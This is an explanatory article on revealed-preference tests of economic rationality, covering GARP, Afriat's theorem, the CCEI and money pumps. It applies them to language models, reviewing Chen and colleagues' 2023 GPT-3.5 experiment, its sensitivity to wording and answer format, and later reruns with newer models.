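# "The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT" and revealed-preference tests of language models

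## How choices can be tested for consistency with a utility function

Economists use revealed preference analysis to infer what people prefer from what they choose. Its main test checks whether one stable set of preferences could account for every choice in a list of choices made at known prices. Economists had run versions of this test on shoppers, students and laboratory animals for decades before *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and made it known as a test of language models.

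Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Someone who maximizes utility always chooses the affordable option with the highest number. Experimenters can't observe these numbers, so they have to test for consistency using only prices and choices.

### Budget lines and revealed preference

Suppose a chooser has 100 points to spend on two goods, A and B. If a unit of A costs 1 point and a unit of B costs 2, the chooser can buy 100 units of A, 50 of B, or any mixture that costs 100 points. These combinations make up the budget line. A bundle written as (20, 40) contains 20 units of A and 40 of B, and prices appear in the same order. The experimenter records the chooser's choice, then changes the prices and repeats this, often for a couple of dozen rounds.

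If someone picks bundle x when bundle y cost no more, x is directly revealed preferred to y. If y cost strictly less, the chooser could have taken y and spent the remaining points on more of something, so a chooser who always wants more must rank x strictly higher. Someone who picks x over y on one budget and y over z on another has also revealed a preference for x over z, even if x and z were never on offer together.

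The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain of comparisons, then the chooser never picked y when x was strictly cheaper. A utility maximizer who always wants more satisfies GARP, because a violation would imply that x has higher utility than x. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in their survey, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, that with only two goods any violation shows up in some pair of choices, so 25 choices can be tested by checking 300 pairs.

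### Afriat's theorem

By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave, increasing utility function that each choice maximizes within its budget. "Concave" means, roughly, that extra units never add more utility than earlier ones did. Without a condition such as "increasing", any set of choices would pass, because a function that gives every bundle the same number is maximized by every choice.

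The proof includes a recipe for building the function. Label the choices t = 1, 2, and so on, with prices $p^t$ and chosen bundles $x^t$. When GARP holds, one can always find numbers $u^t$ and positive weights $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of choices s and t,

$$u^s \leq u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

Here $p^t \cdot x$ is just the cost of bundle x at prices $p^t$. The utility of any bundle x is then

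$$U(x) = \min_t \{\, u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \,\}.$$

Any bundle that was affordable in round t cost no more than $x^t$, so its t-th term in the braces is at most $u^t$, and the minimum can't be higher. The inequalities guarantee that the utility of $x^t$ is exactly $u^t$. So in every round, no affordable bundle has higher utility than the one chosen.

The theorem guarantees that at least one utility function fits a consistent set of choices, and usually many do. The chooser doesn't have to compute a utility or represent one internally. A stored table of 25 answers would also pass, provided the answers contained no cycle.

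### Two budgets, worked through

For example, a chooser with 100 points to spend in each of two rounds might buy more of whichever good is more expensive. At prices (1, 2) the chooser buys (20, 40), and at prices (2, 1) the chooser buys (40, 20). Each bundle costs 100 points in the round where it is chosen, but would have cost only 80 in the other round. Each is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP, so no increasing utility function can fit these choices.

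If the choices are instead (60, 20) at the first prices and (20, 60) at the second, each costs 100 when chosen and 140 in the other round. Neither was affordable when the chooser took the other, so GARP holds. Afriat's recipe, with both u's set to 0 and both weights to 1, gives the utility of a units of A and b units of B as the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, minus 100. But $a^r + b^r$, with r about 0.37, fits the same two choices, so they can't distinguish the two functions, which imply different choices at other prices. At prices (1, 4), maximizing the first function means spending all 100 points on A, while maximizing the second means buying about 69 units of A and 8 of B.

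GARP is a pass-or-fail test, but real subjects make mistakes, so researchers usually also compute the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The index shrinks every budget to a fraction e when comparing bundles, so a choice counts as a preference over a rejected bundle only if that bundle cost at most e times what the chooser spent. The CCEI is the largest e that leaves no violation. In the failing pair, both rejected bundles cost 80 points, so the contradiction remains when the budgets shrink to 90. At 80, neither bundle is strictly cheaper than the budget and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 0.8. The passing pair has a CCEI of 1.

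A second measure, the money pump index, is based on how much a trader could gain by exploiting the inconsistent chooser (Echenique, Lee and Shum, *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, 2011). In round one, the trader sells the chooser (20, 40) for 100 points and buys (40, 20) for 80. In round two, the trader sells (40, 20) for 100 and buys (20, 40) back for 80. The trader ends with the same stock and 40 more points. The index divides this gain by the chooser's total spending: (20 + 20) / 200 = 0.2.

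That is a lot compared with ordinary shoppers. Echenique and colleagues studied two years of supermarket records for 494 households and found that 396 violated GARP at least once, but the index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month.

However, a shopper can satisfy GARP and still be open to a money pump. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes a shopper who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and then (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). A trader could lose 2 units of money in the first round and gain 4 in the second, for a net gain of 2. The shopper still satisfies GARP, and the behaviour may not be odd if the second round is a festive season. GARP excludes only the pumps in which the trader gains in at least one round and loses in none.

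### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

The CCEI has a small technical flaw in that it can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. Suppose the chooser again takes (20, 40) at prices (1, 2), but at prices (2, 1) takes the point where the two budget lines cross, 33⅓ units of each good. That bundle would have cost exactly 100 in the first round, so the first choice is revealed preferred to it. In the second round (20, 40) would have cost only 80, so the second choice is strictly revealed preferred to the first, and GARP fails. But shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the first comparison, so the CCEI is 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent chooser, although the money pump index is 0.1.

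*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) shows how an experiment can avoid this problem. If the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, each choice depends only on its own round's prices and income, and the chooser spends the whole budget, exact ties have probability zero, so a CCEI of 1 means that GARP holds. Rounding prices to a coarse grid would weaken this guarantee.

The dispute over how to interpret the CCEI is harder to resolve through experimental design. Many researchers interpret a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the chooser "wasted" 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the chooser could have reached for less money, but no utility function fits these choices, so the goal is unclear. If the goal is just to end up with the same bundles, the CCEI can misstate the waste. In one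 of his examples, the CCEI is 0.8, but the chooser would have saved 35% by buying each bundle in the other round.

He also disputes using the index to rank people. He imagines Alice, who follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten, and Bob, who switches between two sets every period. Alice looks far more stable, but both have a CCEI of 0.8 at the prices he gives them. This is because the index depends on the worst conflict in the data, not on how often conflicts occur. There is also no principled pass mark. The economist Hal Varian once suggested 0.95, for what he called "sentimental reasons".

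Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by stating its meaning more carefully. For the failing pair above, it means that under any well-behaved utility function, the chooser could have done as well in at least one round with nearly 20 fewer points. Under some such function, they could not have saved materially more than 20 points in any round. Echenique recommends this wording, so the remaining disagreement is about how researchers use the number. A CCEI of 1 on a good set of budgets is clear enough, and a very low one is a reasonable warning sign. There is much less support for the claim that a chooser at 0.99 is more rational than one at 0.97.

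### Could the chooser have failed?

A chooser may also pass because the test made inconsistency difficult or impossible. If one budget line lies entirely inside another, no bundle on the outer line is affordable under the inner budget, so choices from the two budgets cannot form a cycle. If the lines barely cross, a cycle is possible but very unlikely. Economists call a test's ability to detect inconsistent choosers its power.

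The two budgets in the worked example are weak in this sense. To violate GARP strictly, the chooser must take fewer than 33⅓ units of A in the first round and fewer than 33⅓ units of B in the second. Each condition covers a third of its budget line, so someone who chose points at random would meet both only one time in nine and would otherwise appear to be a utility maximizer. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) gives a similar figure, about 12%, for its own two-budget design.

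*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced the standard safeguard. The researcher simulates choosers who pick a point on each budget line at random, with every point equally likely, and counts how many violate GARP. The real subjects' results are informative only when compared with this benchmark. In an experiment on generosity that Andreoni and colleagues reanalysed, 75% of the simulated choosers violated GARP, compared with 9% of the people. In another, on gambles, 91% of the simulated choosers and 44% of the people did. With the 25 random budgets that Chen and colleagues used, 99.9% of the simulated choosers violated GARP.

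A random chooser is still a weak benchmark. In practice, a test's ability to detect inconsistency depends on whether the budget lines cross near the places where subjects actually choose, which Bronars's simulation doesn't account for. Andreoni and colleagues give an example with a pair of budgets on which about 12% of random choosers fail. They then create artificial subjects by mixing the choices of two hypothetical people. Either 25% or none of these artificial subjects fail, depending on where the two people chose. So a population that keeps to a region of each line where violations are unlikely can pass a test that seems demanding, without providing much evidence of consistency.

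### From Samuelson to the laboratory

*New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) traces the theory from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, through Sydney Afriat's theorem in 1967, to Varian, who named GARP in 1982. Varian also proposed a fast way to check the axiom, which made it practical to apply to large datasets.

Raymond Battalio and colleagues ran choice experiments with psychiatric patients in 1973, and John Kagel and colleagues did so with rats and pigeons in 1975. A 2006 study used capuchin monkeys. A later study of psychiatric patients, who earned tokens they could spend only at the hospital store, found almost all of them consistent. Ordinary subjects have sometimes been less consistent. In 1997 Reinhard Sippel had people choose among eight goods under ten different budgets and consume what they chose during the experiment. Of these subjects, 57% violated GARP,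 though few violated it severely.

Experiments with children give some idea of how demanding the test is. *Garp for kids*, by Berry, Harbaugh and Krause, compared 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and college undergraduates. The 7-year-olds were already considerably more consistent than random choice, and the 11-year-olds did better still, but the undergraduates did no better than the 11-year-olds. Mathematical ability was not correlated with consistency. Andreoni and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which even very drunk subjects chose fairly consistently.

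## The 2023 experiment and the simple rules that fit its results

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, through OpenAI's API, an interface for automated requests. The API let them set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In the baseline condition they set it to 0, where the model gives essentially the same answer whenever it receives the same text. The figures below come from their manuscript of 7 November 2023. The paper appeared in PNAS on 12 December.

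### Twenty-five budgets per run

The first message told the model to act as "a human decision maker" and to give the solutions "that you like most". It also required an answer in every round, to prevent replies that an AI can't make decisions. A second message explained the task. In the version about risk, the model had 100 points to divide between two assets, with an equal chance of receiving the return from either one. Each round gave the two returns, such as 0.8 dollars per point for asset A and 0.2 for asset B, and asked for an allocation. At those returns, it takes 1.25 points to get a dollar from A and 5 points to get a dollar from B.

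The researchers drew both returns at random between 0.1 and 1, with at least one at 0.5 or higher. Each run consisted of 25 such budgets and yielded one CCEI. They did 100 runs in each of four domains, or 10,000 decisions in all. Only the goods differed between domains: dollars from two risky assets, dollars today or in a month, dollars for the decision maker or for a stranger, and kilograms of meat or tomatoes. The researchers also repeated comprehension questions 25 times and found no misunderstandings.

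For comparison, the experiment included 347 people, a representative US sample recruited in July 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person was randomly assigned to the baseline, a version with differently worded prices, or a version with a different answer format. The sample sizes in the paper's regressions imply that 115 people were in the baseline. Each person received $6 for making 25 decisions in every domain, which took the median person about half an hour. One in 30 also received a bonus based on one randomly chosen decision. The food choices were hypothetical, so if the chosen decision was about food, the bonus was a flat $50.

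### Higher scores than people

| Domain | GPT runs with no violation | People with no violation | Mean CCEI, GPT | Mean CCEI, people | Price response, GPT | Price response, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95% | 61% | 0.998 | 0.980 | −0.984 | −0.826 |
| Time | 89% | 79% | 0.997 | 0.985 | −0.966 | −0.788 |
| Social | 81% | 52% | 0.997 | 0.967 | −0.951 | −0.681 |
| Food | 92% | 44% | 0.999 | 0.963 | −0.992 | −0.673 |

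The price response is a rank correlation between the relative price of good A and the relative amount of A the chooser gets. A value of −1 means the chooser got relatively less A every time A became relatively more expensive. The human pass rates follow from a statistic in the paper's appendix, which is the share of subjects who pass minus the 0.1% of random choosers who pass.

GPT scored higher than the human subjects in every column. The gaps in mean CCEI are only 0.012 to 0.036, too small to rank the two by rationality given the doubts about the index. The gaps in pass rates are much larger. Almost all random choosers violated GARP, and the paper's figures imply that their CCEI averaged about 0.72, far below both GPT and the human subjects. GPT also did better on three other measures of inconsistency, including the money pump index.

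Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 made little difference to the scores, though the researchers dropped 4.7% and 9.8% of responses, respectively, as invalid. The scores also didn't change significantly when the researchers told the model to act as a man or a woman, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, or an Asian or African American decision maker. The model allocated points in almost exactly the same way when acting as a young child as when acting as a college graduate. Among the human subjects, by contrast, members of minority groups had CCEIs about 0.03 lower than those of white subjects.

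Chen and colleagues find this lack of response somewhat reassuring about algorithmic bias, but also suggest efforts to align the model with human ethics may have suppressed demographic differences. A simpler possibility is that the answers depended almost entirely on the two returns.

### One pattern in four domains

Because most runs were consistent, the researchers could estimate which preferences would produce the choices. They used a family of utility functions with two parameters. Apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect choices, the utility of a units of A and b units of B is

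$$\alpha a^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) b^{\rho}.$$

The weight α measures how much A counts relative to B, except in the risk domain, where it applies to whichever outcome is better. The curvature ρ measures how readily the chooser gives up one good for the other. At ρ = 1 every point goes to the better buy, and lower values produce more even bundles.

| Domain | Weight applies to | GPT: weight | GPT: curvature | People: weight | People: curvature |
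|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | better outcome | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |
| Time | money today | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| Social | own payoff | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| Food | meat | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |

People's fitted preferences vary with the subject. They weight their own payoff far more heavily than a stranger's, but treat money today and money in a month as nearly interchangeable. GPT's fitted preferences are almost the same in every subject, with a weight of about 0.5 and a curvature of 0.47 to 0.52. One chooser's attitudes to financial risk, waiting, strangers and food are unlikely to all produce the same two numbers.

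Those two numbers also have a simple arithmetical meaning. In the formula that Chen and colleagues used for estimation, the share of points spent on A at prices $p_A$ and $p_B$ is

$$\frac{g}{(p_A/p_B)^{r} + g}, \qquad r = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad g = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}.$$

With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, both g and r equal 1. If a point returns M units of A or N units of B, the prices are 1/M and 1/N, so $p_A/p_B$ is N/M and the share becomes

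$$\frac{1}{N/M + 1} = \frac{M}{M+N}.$$

Under this rule, a chooser splits the points in proportion to the returns. If the returns were 0.8 and 0.2, the chooser would put 80 points on A and 20 on B, whatever A and B were.

The fitted values aren't exactly 0.5, but the difference has little effect on the allocations. At returns of 0.8 and 0.2, they imply 80 points on A for risk, 78 for time, 83 for the social task and 79 for food. GPT differs most clearly from people when a point is worth 0.2 dollars to the decision maker and 0.8 to the stranger. The fitted parameters then imply that people keep 70 points and GPT keeps 20. Chen and colleagues describe GPT as more "other-regarding" than people, but a proportional split would give the same result even if GPT had no regard for anyone and treated "yourself" and "the other" only as labels on two numbers.

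The rule comes from putting rounded versions of Chen and colleagues' estimates into their formula. They don't propose it, and it is only a hypothesis about how the model produced its answers. The sample answers in their appendix, which come from the comprehension questions, give it mixed support. Some of these questions asked for an allocation and a reason at returns of 0.8 and 0.2. The model answered 80 and 20 in the social task, exactly as the rule implies, but 75 and 25 for time and 70 and 30 for food. Its reasons were also odd. In the social task it said it kept 80 points to maximize its own return, but keeping all 100 would have done that. In the food task it favoured meat partly because meat "is more expensive", although a point bought four times as much meat as tomato. Anyone with the raw data could test the hypothesis directly by counting how many of the 10,000 allocations are close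 to M/(M+N).

### Rules that can't fail

Even if the proportional rule is wrong in detail, the scores are hard to interpret, because many rules that can be followed without weighing one good against another satisfy GARP on every possible set of budgets.

| Rule | Points on A at returns 0.8/0.2 | Points on A at returns 0.2/0.8 | Utility function that fits | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of points | 50 | 50 | √(ab) | always passes |
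| Everything on the higher return | 100 | 0 | a + b | always passes |
| Split in proportion to returns | 80 | 20 | √a + √b | always passes |
| Equal payoffs | 20 | 80 | the smaller of a and b | always passes |
| Everything on the lower return | 0 | 100 | none | fails, with a CCEI of 0.25 on these two budgets |

The rule in the last row fails because following it means buying 20 units of B in the first round and 20 units of A in the second. Each bundle would have cost only 25 points in the other round.

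It is easy to see why so many rules pass. To violate GARP on two budget lines that cross, a chooser has to end up with less A on the line where A's return is higher. Suppose that the share of points spent on A never falls when A's return rises relative to B's. Then on the line where A's return is higher, the chooser spends at least as many points on A and gets more for each of them, so they end up with more A. With two goods, that excludes every violation. The first three rules in the table all have this property. So does a proportional split rounded to the nearest 10 points, which means that rounding alone can't explain the 5 to 19 runs in each hundred that did fail. Each of those runs must contain at least one pair of rounds in which the model put fewer points on a good whose relative return had gone up. (The equal-payoffs rule passes for another reason: of any two bundles it chooses, one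 contains at least as much of both goods.)

The comparison with random choice shows that GPT's answers were very far from random, but it doesn't show whether GPT weighed the goods or did arithmetic on the two returns, because either method easily beats the random benchmark. Andrews suggests that tests on language models should use richer settings than two goods and a limited number of budgets, since data from models is cheap to collect. Richer settings would catch more careless errors, but they wouldn't distinguish the two methods, because the four passing rules extend to any number of goods and still pass.

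Other consistency tests can have similar flaws. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* measured how well 20 models satisfied several versions of transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The models satisfied one version better as the temperature rose, probably because higher temperatures push every choice towards a coin flip, and choosing by coin flip always satisfies that version.

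### The "as if" reply

Economists can reply that the test was meant to detect only choices that look as if they maximize some utility function, whether or not the chooser weighs the options. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* explains that, on the mainstream interpretation, a theory of rational choice needs no account of the psychological process behind a decision. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applies this standard to an animal about a millimetre long. The researchers varied the relative price of two kinds of bacteria across seven budget lines and found no GARP violations in the worms' average choices. They concluded that the worms chose as if they were maximizing utility, which doesn't require the worms to compare utilities.

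The reply is correct as a defence of the theory. A proportional splitter chooses as if maximizing √a + √b, and someone who knew this could predict its choices on new budgets of the same kind. But the reply also limits what anyone can infer from a high score. A utility function over amounts of money or food implies the same choice whenever the budget is the same, however the question describes it, whereas a rule that operates on the numbers in the question may lead to different choices when the description changes. The difference mattered for GPT-3.5, whose scores fell sharply when Chen and colleagues expressed the same returns as points per unit instead of units per point.

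The difference between the two readings also matters for decision support, the use Chen and colleagues suggest. A good financial adviser would recommend different portfolios to cautious and bold clients, and would ask when each client needed the money. A proportional split is the same for everybody, so although it is perfectly consistent, it could be poor advice for most of the people who receive it.

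Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this worry and checked whether demand sloped downwards, since a chooser whose answers cluster at the corners of the budget, or in some other small area, could score well without responding sensibly to prices. The first table lists the results as the price response. GPT's correlations, from −0.95 to −0.99, are much closer to −1 than people's.

A chooser who ignores prices can get a perfect score on this check too, because the correlation uses the amounts received, not the points spent. Someone who always splits the points 50/50 receives 40 units of A and 10 of B at returns of 0.8 and 0.2, and 10 of A and 40 of B when the returns are reversed. The ratio of the two amounts always equals the ratio of the returns, so the correlation is −1. The fitted curvature is better evidence that GPT's answers responded to the returns, since an equal split would have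 produced a curvature of 0 instead of about 0.5.

### One chooser, a hundred runs

The 100 runs in each domain all came from one model with one set of instructions at temperature 0, so only the random budgets differed between runs. The paper's significance tests nevertheless treat them as a sample of 100 subjects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists this among the standard threats to psychological research on language models, because treating many outputs from one model as independent participants makes the results look more precise than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing sample sizes on statistically independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions. By that standard, the baseline has one unit per domain. The 100 runs are good evidence about how this model would do on other random budgets with the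 same wording, but they provide very little evidence about other models or other prompts.

Chen and colleagues' data show how similar the runs were. To further check the power of their test, they created 10,000 artificial subjects, each with 25 choices drawn at random from the pool of actual choices. If the pool mixes people with different tastes, the artificial subjects should often contradict themselves, even if each real person was consistent.

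| Domain | GPT: actual runs that fail GARP | GPT: artificial subjects that fail | People who fail | People: artificial subjects that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 7.9% | 39% | 95.4% |
| Time | 11% | 26.3% | 21% | 96.6% |
| Social | 19% | 26.0% | 48% | 99.8% |
| Food | 8% | 8.5% | 56% | 99.8% |

Mixing different people's choices produced a contradiction almost every time, while mixing GPT's runs changed little outside the time domain, as it would if a single chooser had made all 2,500 decisions. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on subjects having different preferences, and they interpret the low GPT figures as a sign of homogeneous preferences. In a later summary, Chen and colleagues note that GPT's patterns were highly similar across repetitions. But if the artificial subjects measure the test's power, as in the work of Andreoni and colleagues, then 8% to 26%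 is low power, because GPT's choices stayed in regions of the budget lines where contradictions are unlikely.

The 2023 experiment put all 25 tasks of a run into one prompt, according to *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the original authors. A language model generates each answer from the text so far, including its own earlier answers, so *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that consistency within a conversation may just reflect pressure to continue the same pattern. If that were the main reason for GPT's high scores, choices from different runs should have clashed when the researchers mixed them. Mostly they didn't, so the pattern must come largely from the model's response to the instructions and the returns. The time domain is a partial exception, because its failure rate more than doubled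 when the runs were mixed, and the model may have partly followed its own earlier answers there.

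## How far the results depend on wording, answer format and model

Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with two separate changes to the questions, and GPT-3.5's scores fell sharply with each. In the price framing condition, they stated how many points buy one unit, so a return of 0.8 dollars per point became a price of 1.25 points per dollar. The budgets stayed the same, apart from rounding to two decimals. In the discrete choice condition, the model picked one of 11 bundles from the budget line instead of dividing the 100 points itself.

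| Domain | Price framing: mean CCEI | Price framing: runs below 0.9 | Price framing: price response | 11 options: mean CCEI | 11 options: runs below 0.9 | 11 options: price response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.901 | 34% | −0.053 | 0.843 | 51% | −0.589 |
| Time | 0.884 | 48% | −0.116 | 0.908 | 32% | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.698 | 88% | 0.267 | 0.871 | 33% | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.894 | 49% | −0.499 | 0.780 | 55% | −0.533 |

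In the baseline, the mean CCEI was at least 0.997 in every domain, and the price response was close to −1. Under price framing, the price response almost vanished for risk and time and roughly halved for food. It reversed in the social domain, where the model tended to give relatively more to whichever person's dollars had become more expensive.

Random choosers average about 0.72 on budgets like these, so GPT-3.5's 0.698 in the social domain was no better than chance. The comparison is less exact for the listed options, because the random choosers could pick any point on the budget line.

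The same changes affected people much less than GPT. Across the four domains, price framing lowered mean CCEI by 0.027 for people and 0.154 for GPT. Listing 11 options lowered it by 0.147 for GPT and by 0.009 for people, too little to distinguish from zero.

When asked in the comprehension questions, GPT-3.5 correctly converted 90 points, at 1.25 points per dollar, into 72 dollars. Its sample allocations still changed with the wording. In single examples using the budget with returns of 0.8 and 0.2, the points it put on the first good fell from 75 to 40 for time, but rose from 80 to 100 in the social task and from 70 to 80 for food.

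### Possible causes

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 followed patterns common in its training text. Texts about dividing money often mention a "50-50 split", so the model may have chosen allocations closer to the midpoint when the prices appeared in an unfamiliar form. A list of options may instead have evoked "all or nothing" and led the model to choose the first or last entry. Chen and colleagues call these explanations speculative and did not test them.

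A strict 50-50 habit can't explain the model's low GARP scores under price framing, because always splitting the points equally satisfies GARP, and so does always equalizing the payoffs. The model must have moved irregularly between different splits.

The "all or nothing" conjecture fits better. A chooser who always took the last option would satisfy GARP, but one who switched between the two ends of the budget line regardless of prices would sometimes put everything on the lower return and violate it. The researchers did find many more choices at the ends of the line when they listed the options.

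The lists also showed only final amounts, such as 72 dollars from A or 2 from B, and left out the returns per point. To follow a simple rule such as splitting the points in proportion to the returns, the model would first have had to work out the returns. The 11 options correspond to splits in steps of 10 points, and a proportional split rounded to the nearest 10 still satisfies GARP, so having fewer options doesn't explain the drop by itself.

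### Consistency within one wording and invariance across wordings

A person can be perfectly consistent under each of two wordings and still choose differently between them. Suppose someone always splits 100 points in proportion to the two numbers in the question. If the question gives returns of 0.8 and 0.2, they put 80 points on A and get (64, 4). If it describes the same budget with prices of 1.25 and 5 points, they put 20 points on A and get (16, 16). They follow the proportional rule under the first wording and always get equal payoffs under the second. Both rules pass GARP on every set of budgets, so their CCEI would be 1 in both conditions.

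The conflict appears only if the experimenter pools choices from the two wordings. Suppose the second question gives prices of 1 and 6.67 points instead. The chooser then buys about 13 units of each good. That bundle would have cost only 82 points at the first question's prices, and (64, 4) would have cost only 91 at the second's, so the two choices together violate GARP. Chen and colleagues scored each condition separately, which can't reveal such conflicts. GPT-3.5 did worse than the imaginary chooser, since its choices conflicted with each other within the price framing alone.

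*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) treats logical consistency and invariance to irrelevant context as separate requirements of rationality, and concludes that language models don't fully meet them. Andrews recommends giving the model one role and one subject in each batch of questions and testing consistency only within the batch. This is sensible for GARP, because one set of preferences need not cover both groceries and pensions. But restating units per point as points per unit changes neither the role nor the subject, so the choices should stay the same.

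### Newer models in 2025

In July 2025 Wang and colleagues, including Liu and Zhong from the 2023 study, published a rerun with four newer models. OpenAI's GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) were large, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, were much smaller. The team covered only the risk and social tasks, with 100 runs per model in each condition. In the baseline, they asked the 25 questions one at a time. In separate variations, they put all 25 into one prompt or listed 21 options per question.

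| Model | Domain | Mean CCEI, one question at a time | Mean CCEI, all 25 in one prompt | Mean CCEI, 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
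| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 in every format. The small models' scores fell most when they had to answer all the questions at once. Qwen scored 0.739 on risk, close to what random choosers scored in the 2023 experiment.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o eliminated the harm done by listing the options. But their list gave ways to split the points, from (0, 100) to (100, 0) in steps of 5, and the question still stated both returns. A model that splits points in proportion to the returns only has to pick the nearest entry. The 2023 lists gave payoffs without returns, so GPT-4o might still do badly on them.

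The team also didn't rerun price framing, although it had produced the lowest score of the 2023 experiment in one of the two domains they kept. The near-perfect scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are therefore good evidence of consistency under the original wording, but they don't show whether the models would make the same choices under price framing.

When the researchers multiplied both returns by 10, 100 and 1,000, Qwen's CCEI on risk fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802, respectively. Relative prices stayed the same, so a chooser who split the points in proportion to the returns would have given the same answers at every scale.

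### Earlier answers in view

In the baseline of the 2025 rerun, each new question came with all the earlier questions and answers, so a model could score well by repeating its first answer. A model that put 70 points on A in all 25 rounds would satisfy GARP at any prices, as any fixed split does. But that first answer could have been arbitrary, and the same model might put 40 points on A in a new conversation.

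Even when all 25 questions are in one prompt, each answer can depend on those before it, so comparing the two formats can't show how much of a score comes from copying. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small models' losses may instead occur because a single prompt leaves less room for sequential reasoning.

Human subjects in these experiments can also remember their earlier choices, so the shared history doesn't give the model an unfair advantage. The history matters more for predicting what a model will choose in a fresh conversation. An experimenter who wants to predict that should put each budget in a separate session, which would also meet Andrews's condition that each choice depend only on its own round's prices and income.

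### Option order and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, put each question in a separate session. They tested 12 models available in June 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each question offered two investment portfolios, A and B, and gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of each. The model answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. The study examined properties related to GARP, but it was not a GARP test because it had no budget lines.

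When one portfolio had a higher expected return and lower risk, all 12 models favoured it. Their rankings were also nearly transitive. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1, where 1 means no cycles, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

Buchanan and Foster calculated these scores after asking each question in both orders and removing the effect of order, which was often large. When A and B were the same portfolio, an unbiased chooser would pick each letter half the time, but GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite picked one letter almost every time. This bias can decide the choice when two portfolios are close, though it is harmless when they are identical. Someone who asks each question once, in one order, may therefore find more cycles than the corrected scores suggest.

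Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others often changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other, though it should have made no difference. Buchanan and Foster's index for this is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.301 for GPT-4o and 0.503 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. If the odds on a portfolio drop from 9:1 to 3:1, it is still the more likely choice, which is how the models could keep an orderly ranking while the strength of their preferences shifted. If the odds start at 2:1, the same threefold drop makes the other portfolio the more likely choice.

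Position effects also appeared in a GARP-based test on moral questions. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) queried 39 models in October 2024. The models rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, such as that using personal data without consent is acceptable if society benefits significantly. They chose their ratings freely in the first round, but in each of the next 160 they had to pick from a list of 100 sets of ratings. All the sets in a list met a constraint that worked like a budget, so a model could move one rating in the direction it preferred only by accepting a less preferred rating on another statement. Several models chose "Option 1" throughout.

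Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of simulated random choosers, whereas chance alone would produce about two. Seror notes that the models still don't satisfy GARP, partly because a random list may leave out the answer a consistent chooser would have wanted. The seven included Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, so size wasn't decisive. The ratings that best fitted the seven models' choices lay between 2.2 and 3.06, near the middle of the scale, so a habit of picking moderate answers could explain much of their consistency.

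### Personas and expert roles

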